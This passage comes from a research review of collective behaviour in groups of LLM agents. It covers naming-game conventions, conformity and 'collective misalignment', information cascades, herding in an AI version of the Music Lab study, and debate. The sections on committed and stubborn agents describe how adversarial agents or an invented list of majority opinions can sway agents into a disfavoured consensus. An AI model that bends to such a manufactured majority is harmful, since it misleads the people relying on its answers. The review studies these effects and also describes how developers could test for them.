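A simulation can produce polarisation because its designers built disagreement into it. In *Physics of Agents*, personas have political identities, and prompts label some sources as ones the agent tends to disagree with. In the random networks, these labels are unrelated to the personas, so a very liberal persona may read a liberal argument from a source it supposedly disagrees with. Because the labels are random, the gap between the friendly and unfriendly weights is good evidence that labels change how agents respond. It is weak evidence about whether agents would come to treat one another as opponents without being told to. Repeating the same runs without the labels would show how much they contribute.

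The relative cut-offs that El and colleagues used to classify groups add to the problem. For Gemma on mathematics, a group with high conviction counts as polarised unless its net opinion exceeds 0.994. When 32 agents cast five votes each, one dissenting vote out of 160 lowers the net opinion to 0.9875, so a high-conviction group that an ordinary observer would call unanimous counts as polarised.

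Bin Tareaf used a feed that ranks posts higher when their author's opinion is close to the reader's. This encourages segregation whatever a society's members are like, so the overall level of segregation partly reflects the feed's design. Comparisons between personality mixes are still informative because all of them used the same feed.

These setups mostly favour division, but the agents often agreed anyway. Yazici and colleagues assigned their agents opposing stances, and the agents converged. In El and colleagues' random networks, consensus became more common over time even though about half of the ties were unfriendly. In these experiments, telling copies of one model to disagree was usually not enough to prevent them from agreeing.

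The specialist groups in CoevolveSim are another exception, but their members disagreed at the start because their weights differed, not because a prompt told them to take opposing sides. Ten rounds of seeing their neighbours' answers reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. This evidence comes from small models of a single family judging medical facts, so it is not yet clear whether leading models from rival developers would stay divided on political questions.

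## Can a group settle on a view that its members would reject alone?

Groups of AI agents that reach agreement often settle on the view their shared model already favoured, but researchers have found two ways a group can settle on the view its members favour less. In a word-matching game, the agents' reactions to their recent results led some groups away from the word a newcomer would choose. In majority-following experiments, a large majority kept groups in a position they would not have reached if they had started evenly split.

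### The naming game

The *naming game* is a simple model of how a group comes to share a word without anyone choosing it for the group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice.
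3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent sees both choices and adds them to a memory of its last five games.

The program then picks another pair. The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and doesn't mention a group, so the agents have no reason to aim for anything beyond matching their current partner.

In the main experiment, the words were ten single letters. Most pairs failed to match at first, but then one letter became dominant. Groups settled on a shared letter within 15 population rounds (a unit of time that scales with group size) in three of the four models, and somewhat later in Llama 2. Groups of 200 also reached consensus.

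### A bias that appears in the third game

Although the ten letters were equally good, groups settled on some much more often than others, and the favourites varied by model. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and compared the letter an agent chose first, when its memory was empty, with the letter groups settled on.

| Model | First choices of M | Groups settling on M, out of 40 |
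|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split, yet both newer Llama models settled on M every time. (The Claude result is weaker evidence. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.)

The bias came from how agents reacted to their early games. After one game, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always kept its letter if it had matched and switched to its partner's letter if it had not, whichever letter that was. Agents first favored M in their third game, choosing it 56% of the time across the most likely histories. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each match on M then made M more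 likely in later games.

Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias in agents that are individually unbiased. The agents are unbiased in their first choice, but a researcher could find the same bias in a single agent by giving it an invented history of two failed games. The group matters because it puts its members into situations that a test of first choices leaves out.

### Did the models already know the game?

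Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that the program cut an agent's list down to the last word it had matched on, which makes agreement nearly automatic. The second is that the models may have read about such games in training. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge.

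In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also asked several models how many opponents they faced, and every answer was "one". An agent that follows the two-player advice would keep its first successful word. In a group, different pairs would then keep different words, preventing a general consensus.

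The objections give some reason to doubt the word "spontaneous", since a model that knows about coordination games may have learned from them to repeat what works. But they don't explain why groups favour M over Q. The follow-up study described next also weakens the first objection, because an agent's memory there drops its oldest game, with no cutting rule, and nearly all groups still reached consensus.

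### Larger groups, more certain outcomes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran the game with four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". (Ariel Flint is the Ariel Flint Ashery of the earlier study.)

Calling a language model for every choice would have made large groups unaffordable, so the researchers stored each model's choice probabilities in advance. One past game has four possible outcomes, because each player chose one of two words. The number of possible memories of zero to five games is therefore

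1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

For each memory, they gave the model the corresponding prompt and read its scores for the two words, w₁ and w₂. They converted these scores to a probability:

P(word 1) = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)),

where T is the temperature, set at 0.5. In the simulation, an agent looks up the probability for its current memory and draws a word at random. The results closely matched those from live calls, and the method made it practical to simulate groups of 10,000 and to repeat some runs 100,000 times.

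Interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some of them. Agents running GPT-4o or Llama leaned slightly towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" more often than single agents did.
- It created new ones. Agents running the same two models had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- It reversed others. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but Llama groups of six or more favoured "gay".

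The word a group settled on also depended on the model. For "her" and "his", all four models started from nearly the same position, but groups running Phi and QwQ settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Outcomes became more predictable as groups grew. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African":

| Group size | Runs settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
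| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, one lucky early match can decide which word wins. In a large group, thousands of early games average out, so the result depends on the small bias in how agents react to each history. Above a critical size, the same word won every time. That size was 2 for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". However, large Llama groups often failed to agree on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more", and a few small QwQ groups never settled between "husband" and "wife".

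Flint and colleagues explain the certainty with equations for the share of agents in each memory state in an infinitely large group. For some words, only one consensus is stable, so the group must reach it. For others, consensus on either word is stable, and the result depends on the starting point. Groups of agents with empty memories always start in the region that leads to the favoured word, but a group that started in agreement on the other word could stay with it.

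In this study, "misalignment" means a gap between what a single agent prefers at the start of the game and what the group settles on. Flint and colleagues state that this does not correspond to misalignment with human values. An agent that plays "her" because its partners do is trying to score points, so its choice is weak evidence of its views on women.

The effects persisted when the researchers changed the payoffs, the memory length and the temperature. When agents gave each other short reasons for their choices, groups of initially neutral agents still developed a bias, and the bias still grew with group size. The researchers did not establish whether reversals occur in that version.

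### When a majority outweighs the members' own bias

De Marzo and colleagues' second study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used real positions instead of words in a game. In its main runs, each agent in a group of 50 saw every other agent's position before choosing its own.

De Marzo and colleagues had groups of Gemma 3 27B agents choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to gender self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups stayed there and others switched. When 90% started there, nearly all groups stayed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups moved to renewable energy even if a large majority started with fossil fuels.

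In the groups that stayed, the agents kept supporting the position their own bias opposed, because each one saw a large majority for it. Physicists call this a *metastable state*, a state that lasts a long time although another is favoured. A finite group will eventually leave it through an unlikely run of dissenting choices. In the magnet model that shares this curve, the expected time before this happens grows exponentially with the size of the group.

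### Deriving the boundary

The majority-force curve gives the conditions for such a state. If a choice of the first option counts as +1 and of the second as −1, the average new choice is tanh(β(m + h)), where β is the majority force, h the intrinsic bias and m the net opinion. The group stays where it is, apart from random fluctuations, when this average equals the current net opinion:

m = tanh(β(m + h)).

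When h is positive, the agents lean towards the first option. If β is also above 1 and h is small, the equation has three solutions. The highest is a consensus that agrees with the bias, and the lowest is a consensus against it. The middle solution is a tipping point. A group above it moves up to the favoured consensus, and a group below it moves down to the contrary one.

As h increases, the tipping point and the contrary consensus move towards each other until they meet and disappear. Where they meet, the curve tanh(β(m + h)) only touches the straight line m, so both have a slope of 1:

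β[1 − tanh²(β(m + h))] = 1.

Since tanh(β(m + h)) equals m at that point, this becomes β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this value back into the first equation gives the critical bias:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − arctanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where arctanh is the inverse of tanh. A contrary consensus can last only if the bias is smaller than h_c.

For β = 2, the square root is about 0.707 and its arctanh is about 0.881, so h_c ≈ 0.707 − 0.881/2 ≈ 0.27. The next table shows two groups that start with 95% of members on the contrary side (m = −0.9). To keep the arithmetic simple, all agents choose again at the same time.

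| Step | Net opinion, h = 0.1 | Net opinion, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −0.93 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.93 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.93 | 0.64 |
| 6 | −0.93 | 0.97 |

With h = 0.1, the contrary consensus holds, with about 97% of members on that side. The tipping point for this group is at m = −0.20, so any contrary majority above about 60% tends to grow. With h = 0.4, the contrary consensus dissolves, slowly at first and then quickly.

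The formula also indicates roughly how strong a preference a majority can override. The last column below shows how often an agent whose bias is exactly at the critical value would pick its favoured side if it saw an evenly split group.

| β | Critical bias | Picks favoured side at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

At β = 2, a group can override only fairly mild preferences among its members, but at β = 4 it can stay nearly unanimous for a position that its members would almost never choose when the group is evenly split.

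### How many questions fall inside the boundary

De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for each model and pair of positions, then checked which side of the boundary each combination fell on. For Gemma 3 27B, over 60% of the pairs fell on the side where a contrary consensus can last, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. The share was lower for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which follow majorities less closely.

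To test the boundary, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten groups per pair, starting each group with 95% of its members on the disfavoured side. Groups generally stayed there if the pair was inside the boundary and moved to the favoured side if it was outside. This is good evidence for the formula, because the researchers fitted it only to the choices of single agents shown different lists, then tested it on whole groups.

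### Committed minorities

A group might end up on the contrary side because some agents pushed it there. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this in the naming game by starting groups in full agreement on one letter and instructing some agents to always play the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
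|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when two thirds of the agents were committed to Q. For comparison, the researchers cite an experiment on people that found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models with thresholds between 10% and 40%. The differences between models are approximate because the Llama 3 groups were larger, had shorter memories and had three runs per condition instead of ten. For the other models, a conversion also counted only if it happened within 30 population rounds.

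These committed agents stayed in the group, but De Marzo and colleagues added *stubborn agents*, which never change position, and later removed them. They put 35 stubborn supporters of biological sex classification into a group of 50 Gemma agents. The 50 regular agents switched to that side and stayed there after the stubborn ones left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn opponents produced only a temporary shift.

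The same equation predicts how many stubborn agents are needed. Let z be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of regular ones, and let s be +1 or −1 according to the side they support. Regular agents respond to the net opinion of the whole list, which is (m + zs)/(1 + z), so the group settles where

m = tanh(β[(m + zs)/(1 + z) + h]).

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the favoured consensus disappears when z passes about 0.28, so 15 stubborn opponents can overturn it in a group of 50 regular agents. If they then leave, the group stays on the contrary side, with the same 97% majority as before. Only six stubborn agents on the favoured side are needed to bring the group back, because the members' own bias helps. Llama groups in the naming game showed a similar asymmetry, with M harder to overturn than Q.

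To test the predictions, De Marzo and colleagues raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents step by step and recorded when each group switched. The measured tipping points varied but were close to the predicted ones on average. Groups with the same members and the same number of stubborn agents could hold opposite positions, depending on which side the earlier pressure had come from. The agents had no memory, so the list of current positions was the only trace of that pressure.

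The researchers emphasise that adversarial agents can sometimes be enough even when they make up less than 10% of the group. Their main example needed a much larger presence, with 35 stubborn agents making up 41% of the list that the others saw. They also point out that agents respond to what they see, so a few accounts that post often could have the same effect as many.

### Groups in which agents see only their contacts

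In these experiments, any agent could meet or see any other. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether predictions from such groups carry over to networks. They simulated 1,000 agents running the small model Mistral 7B. Each agent decided whether to reshare a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it.

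The same proportion of sharers had very different effects depending on how many contacts an agent had. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts reshared the post at most 1% of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents' response to sharers, measured in one large group, therefore poorly predicted how posts would spread through a network. When the researchers applied that response based on the proportion of sharers, it predicted that every post would take off from the smallest number of initial sharers. When they applied it based on the number of sharers, it predicted hardly any spread.

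Agents' responses, measured separately for each number of contacts, predicted the full simulations well, including the tipping points. On networks with a few highly connected agents, a post reached at least half the agents if enough of them had shared it at the start. That threshold ranged from 6% to 15% of agents, depending on the post. The study covers one model, one prompt and four posts. Agents could not undo a share, so these groups could not return to an earlier state, as De Marzo and colleagues' groups could. Despite these limits, a boundary calculated for agents that see 49 others is probably wrong for agents that see five.

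An attacker's position may matter too. Baumann and Starnini cite another 2026 study in which far fewer committed agents could overturn a convention if they held the best-connected positions. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that denser connections sped up agreement in a misinformation-detection task but made agents more likely to agree confidently on a wrong answer.

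### Can aligned agents be misaligned as a group?

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that individually aligned agents can form groups that are stably misaligned, and that testing models individually does not guarantee that groups of them will be safe. Their experiments show that a majority can keep a group on a view its members are biased against, but it is less clear whether this amounts to misalignment in the usual sense.

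In this study, the "aligned" position is whichever one a group moves to from an even start. Nothing is at stake between "cats" and "dogs", but people disagree about which position is right on gun rights or immigration, and a model's developer may not have intended its preference there. The theory predicts that the strongest preferences are the hardest to override, as happened with renewable energy. Developers train models especially firmly on matters such as refusing to help with weapons, so a group may be unable to override those behaviours, though the experiments did not test them.

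The researchers also estimated the bias h from agents that could see a list of other agents' positions. Seeing an evenly split list is different from seeing no list, and the fitted bias tended to shrink as the list grew. To call the agents "individually aligned", the researchers would need an independent baseline, which they could get by asking the same question without a list.

Agents had to choose one of two positions. They saw no arguments for either and could not answer "neither" or "it depends". Arguments might help a group escape a consensus that its members would reject alone, if the side they favour individually has better ones, or might strengthen that consensus if everyone repeats the majority's arguments. All the agents in a group also ran the same model. Mixing models might not help much, because the nine models' biases were mostly in the same direction, but the study did not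 test this.

The most important limitation is how the groups started. The contrary groups either began with a large majority set up by the experimenters or came under pressure from stubborn agents. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, if 50 agents first chose as they would when facing an even split, a contrary majority of more than 60% would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand groups. The naming game doesn't have this problem, because the agents in its reversals started with empty memories and their first preference had been measured, but they were choosing words to earn points.

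De Marzo and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve kept its form when they changed the wording or the group size, and at three temperatures. Larger groups conformed at least as strongly as smaller ones and showed less bias, so the researchers expect them to be at least as vulnerable. They acknowledge that a change of wording can move a question across the boundary, so the percentages inside it depend on the prompt as well as the model.

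They also note that an attacker doesn't need a real group, because a made-up list of other agents' opinions can shift a single agent in the same way. This makes the weakness easier to exploit but also to test for, since a developer can show one agent invented majorities of different sizes and record when its answer changes.

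## Do early errors correct themselves when later systems see earlier choices?

Early errors tend to fade if later agents keep using their own judgement, and to last if later agents mostly copy. In the largest experiment on this question, groups of people moved back towards what they would have chosen independently, but groups of language models did this much less reliably.

### The information-cascade model

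In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee published a model in which sensible people who watch one another choose can all end up wrong. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch separately published another such model that year. In theirs, people choose in turn between two options, one of which is right. Each person has a private signal that points to the right option with a fixed probability (70% in this example), and sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Everyone reasons correctly, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

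1. The first agent follows its signal and is right 70% of the time.
2. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the two clues cancel and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two choices differ, they cancel and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If they match, the third agent copies them even when its own signal disagrees. The first choice cancels its signal, and the second choice still counts for something because a matching signal makes that choice more likely. The popular option now has a 57% chance of being right.
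4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have copied regardless, so the third choice tells it nothing. It faces the same decision as the third agent and copies too, as does everyone after it.

The first two agents are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree and the process starts again. About 25% of sequences therefore settle on the wrong answer (0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195)). If 25 agents had voted using only their own signals, the majority would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

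A line of 1,000 agents who all chose the same option is right about 75% of the time, no more often than a line of two, because the additional choices add no evidence.

The result depends on how agents break ties. If the second agent always trusted its own clue when the two clues cancelled, 16% of sequences would lock onto the wrong answer, compared with 30% if it always copied the first agent. Cascades are also fragile, because the whole record of earlier choices is only as informative as one clue that is right 75% of the time. An agent known to have a clue that is right 80% of the time would follow that clue even if it contradicted the earlier choices, so its choice would give later agents new information.

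Sharing some private evidence may not be enough to prevent a cascade. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) analyses a sequence of language-model agents and finds that a cascade forms even if each agent passes its private observations to a limited number of later agents.

### How language models weigh private and public clues

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a version of the cascade task. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, and the prompt gave the reliability of each. The study estimated how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 means the model took the clue at face value.

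| Subject | Reliability of each clue | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser | Followed own clue when the evidence cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 55% | 0.81 | about 1.55 | 40% |
| Medicine | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models gave other agents too much weight only when every clue was weak. They made no distinction between human and AI advisers.

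The study describes the result for law as a shift towards social conformity, but the error is small in absolute terms. A weight of 1.55 means the models treated a clue that was right 55% of the time as if it were right 58% of the time. The study also used a different subject for each level of reliability, so the models may have been reacting to legal cases rather than to weak evidence. Because the researchers made up the advisers' decisions, the test could not show what happens when one model's error reaches the next.

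In another experiment with explicit private signals, language models herded less than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a study of financial professionals using language models instead. The models followed their private signals 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

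### The Music Lab experiment with AI agents

In most real choices, people don't know how reliable their information is. In the 2006 "Music Lab" study by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some saw how often others in their group had downloaded each song, and the rest saw no counts. Seeing the counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

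Hashemi and colleagues built a version for AI agents, in which the agents saw only the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. The agent looked through the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw.

Each of the 13 models had 17 separate "worlds". One was the independent group of 1,440 agents, and the other 16 were groups of 720 that saw the counts, eight with the songs in random order and eight with the songs ranked by recommendations. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Because agents saw the counts both when they picked songs and when they judged them, an early lead could help a song twice, by getting it read and by making a favourable verdict more likely.

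For every model, seeing the counts moved recommendations away from the independent baseline. The average divergence was about nine times that of the human groups when the songs were in random order, and four times when they were ranked. Ranking increased the divergence in 12 of the 13 models.

Worlds running the same model also ended up with very different recommendations. With ranked lists, unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the models, compared with 0.0028 for independent groups of the same size. About 57% of the recommendations in one world would have had to go to different songs to match another world, versus about 7% for independent groups.

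The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less affected than the other eight. Three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than the human groups when the lists were ranked. All 13 models were less predictable than people when the order was random.

Hashemi and colleagues checked whether these results depended on the experiment's settings. Making the eight non-reasoning models' outputs less random did not reduce the effect. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut the average divergence with ranked lists from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201. Agents that read more therefore stayed closer to their independent preferences, but small early differences still led the worlds to different outcomes.

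### How much the first 30 agents mattered

To measure how much early choices mattered, the researchers compared two predictors of a song's later success. The first was the song's share of recommendations from the first 30 agents in the same world, which they correlated with its share among all later agents. The second was its share in the independent world, which they correlated with its final share. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

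| | Independent world, random order | First 30, random order | Independent world, ranked | First 30, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

Early and late agents running the same model have similar tastes, so their choices could correlate highly even without influence. But without influence, the choices of 1,440 independent agents should predict later choices better than those of the first 30 agents. Instead, the first 30 were the better predictor in all 13 models when the lists were ranked, and in every model except GPT-5 when they were not. In the ranked Gemma 3 4B worlds, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, even though that ranking was only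 weakly related to what the model's agents chose independently.

### Did the groups correct themselves?

To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, then measured how closely each half's song ranking matched the ranking in the independent world. If a group was correcting itself, the later half should match better.

The human groups improved in 15 of 16 worlds. Their average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with unranked songs, and from 0.58 to 0.66 with ranked ones. Among the AI groups, some worlds moved closer to the independent ranking and others moved away, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero.

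A change near zero can mean that the group was stuck with its early choices, as Gemma 3 4B seems to have been, or that it started close to its independent ranking and had little to correct. The second explanation fits GPT-5 better.

The experiment may also have been too short to detect slow correction. Suppose each new choice depends partly on a song's independent appeal, with weight 1 − w, and partly on its current share, with weight w. After n choices, the gap between the song's share and its appeal is then roughly proportional to

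n^(−(1 − w)).

About 80% of a gap that exists after 30 agents is gone after 720 if w = 0.5, but only 27% is gone if w = 0.9. Both groups would eventually correct themselves, though the group with w = 0.9 could easily look stuck. Hashemi and colleagues likewise say that their results don't rule out correction over longer sequences. But correction can fail permanently if agents respond to a lead more than proportionally, as they do when the majority force is above 1.

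The comparison with people is approximate. The human participants listened to music and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could sample as many songs as they liked, and when the songs were unranked they saw a grid instead of a list. Nobody has tested people on the version built for AI agents, so some of the gap may come from these differences.

In the independent condition, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, but most models did not. Some of the herding among people with ranked lists may therefore have been a preference for the top of the page. If so, popularity itself influenced people less than it appeared to, and the gap between people and models may be larger than measured.

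"Error" also has a limited meaning in this experiment, because no song is the right answer. For questions that do have right answers, Hashemi and colleagues cite work by Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), who found that wrong answers from peers misled models more often than right answers corrected them. If that holds along a chain of agents, an early mistake will spread more easily than a later correction.

### Do more capable models herd more or less?

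In the song experiment, more capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 with ranked lists and −0.55 with random order, though the second figure was just short of statistical significance. For unpredictability relative to each model's baseline, the correlation was −0.73 with ranked lists and −0.72 with random order.

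De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models followed the majority more closely in experiments with the letters "k" and "z".

The difference between the tasks could explain this. In the letter experiment, the other agents' choices are the only information available, so a model that understands the situation has no better basis for choosing. In the song experiment, the agent can also consider titles, lyrics and its persona's tastes. A capable model might make better use of these and depend less on the counts. The same ability would then make a model follow the majority more in the letter experiment and less in the song experiment.

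Several studies suggest that models follow others more when they have less basis for an answer of their own. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models on nine tasks and found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for it. The six models that solved at least 70% of the problems alone conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Asch's original experiment. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) also found more conformity on harder questions. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models readily moved to an answer close to their own but hardly ever to a distant one, and ten peers were often no more persuasive than five.

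Other results fit this pattern less well. Average ability did not significantly predict conformity across the 12 models in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) also found no clear relationship between ability and conformity: Llama 3.3 70B conformed 92% of the time, the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro 79%, and GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model tested, 64%. Yet GPT-4o-mini was one of the models most affected by the counts in the song experiment. In De Marzo and colleagues' second study, the larger model in each family usually had a somewhat higher majority force, even though the options were real political positions rather than letters. But those agents saw only the names of the positions and had no arguments to assess.

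The two experiments also cover different generations of models, with only GPT-4o appearing in both. It was one of the more capable models in the letter experiment, but it scores 11 on the index used for the song experiment, where the highest score is 48. Majority-following could therefore rise with capability among older models and fall among newer ones. Reasoning may also explain the difference between the results. The models in the letter experiment answered quickly, while the highest-scoring models in the song experiment reasoned first, so the data can't fully separate the effects of reasoning and general ability.

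The difference in tasks is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. Researchers could test it directly by running the same models through the song experiment twice, once as before and once with random codes in place of the titles and lyrics. If the most capable models followed the counts least in the first version and most in the second, the difference in tasks would explain the conflict.

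### Predicting a cascade from one agent's responses

If herding depends this much on the situation, a general conformity score won't predict whether a particular error will spread. Researchers instead have to measure how single agents respond to that error, as in Baumann and Starnini's resharing experiment, where single agents' responses to posts predicted how the posts spread through a network.

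Each agent's prompt included the number of accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. The researchers tested each combination of these numbers 200 times for each of four posts, with agents following from 1 to 155 accounts. This took about two million queries per post.

To get from one decision to a whole cascade, they first allowed for repeated exposure. The program asks an agent again each time another of its contacts shares the post. If f(j, k) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares when j of them have, then the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

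F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

An agent that has only a 10% chance of sharing at each exposure will have shared with a probability of 41% after five.

The second step uses a standard theory of cascades on networks. It starts with an estimate of the probability that an agent's contact has shared, uses F to calculate how many agents would then share, and updates the estimate. Repeating this until the estimate stops changing gives the final size of the cascade.

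A simplified case shows why some posts spread widely and others don't. Suppose every agent has three contacts, and one of an agent's contacts has just shared a post. If the agent shares it too, its other two contacts see it. When one of three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", an agent shared it 82% of the time. Each new sharer would therefore lead to 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 more on average, and the post would spread from almost any starting point. For "The police should be defunded", the probability under the same condition was 23%, so each sharer would lead to only 0.46 more on average, and the post would usually stop spreading.

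On the simulated sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, the corresponding figure for the gun post was 0.79. That is slightly too low for a single sharer to set off a large cascade, but a starting group of about 1.6% of agents was enough for the post to reach about 73%. The other three posts had figures between 0.03 and 0.33, and their reach increased only gradually with the size of the starting group.

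### Why simpler measurements fail

Measuring one response curve and applying it to every agent takes less work. Baumann and Starnini tried several such curves and compared the predicted cascades with those from the full set of measurements. The errors below are averages over four posts and three kinds of network.

| Response applied to every agent | Average error in the final share of agents reached |
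|---|---|
| Average over all numbers of contacts, each counted once | 14 percentage points |
| The same average, weighted by how many agents have each number | 9 |
| The same average, weighted by how often a cascade reaches such agents | 8 |
| Response in a large group, applied by proportion of sharers | 34 |
| Response in a large group, applied by number of sharers | 45 |

The simple average fails mainly because agents with many contacts need a smaller proportion of sharers before they join in. In the network with a few highly connected agents, 71% of agents had three to five contacts. Only 11% had ten or more, but their contact counts varied so much that they made up 94% of the average. This made ordinary agents seem far too willing to share. The average predicted that posts would take off from a starting group of 1% or less, whereas the full measurements put the threshold at 4–13%.

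The large-group response fails for a different reason. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared, applying the response by proportion treats the agent as if about 52 of 155 contacts had shared. That is usually enough to make the agent share, so this method predicted far too much spread. Applying the response by number treats the agent as if one of 155 contacts had shared, which has almost no effect, so this method predicted almost no spread.

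No fixed correction would make the average accurate, because the average usually predicted too much spread but predicted too little for the gun post on the sparse network. In that case, it predicted a 45% chance of sharing for an agent with one sharer among three contacts, but the measured chance was 82%.

The full method works partly because the agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers, so measuring their response to those numbers captures everything that affects their decisions. Even so, the post about the police spread a little earlier among the real agents than the measurements predicted. Agents that remember earlier exchanges, have different personas or read one another's arguments would need separate measurements for each of these factors. The method already requires many measurements, because the number of combinations to test grows with the square of the largest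 number of contacts.

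## Does discussion improve a group's answers?

On questions with a right answer, a group of agents that discusses and then votes often does better than one agent answering alone, but usually no better than the same agents voting without discussion. Discussion helps when agents can tell good answers from bad ones, and researchers have recently had some success training them to do so.

### How a debate works

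In *multi-agent debate*, several agents, usually copies of one model, work on the same question:

1. Each agent answers independently.
2. Each agent reads the others' latest answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a revised answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program takes the most common final answer.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) credit an early study by Du and colleagues (2023) with showing that debate among agents could correct false statements and improve factual accuracy. But when a debate ends in a vote, the vote alone might produce the gain. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare the debate with a vote on the agents' first answers.

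### Debate against a vote

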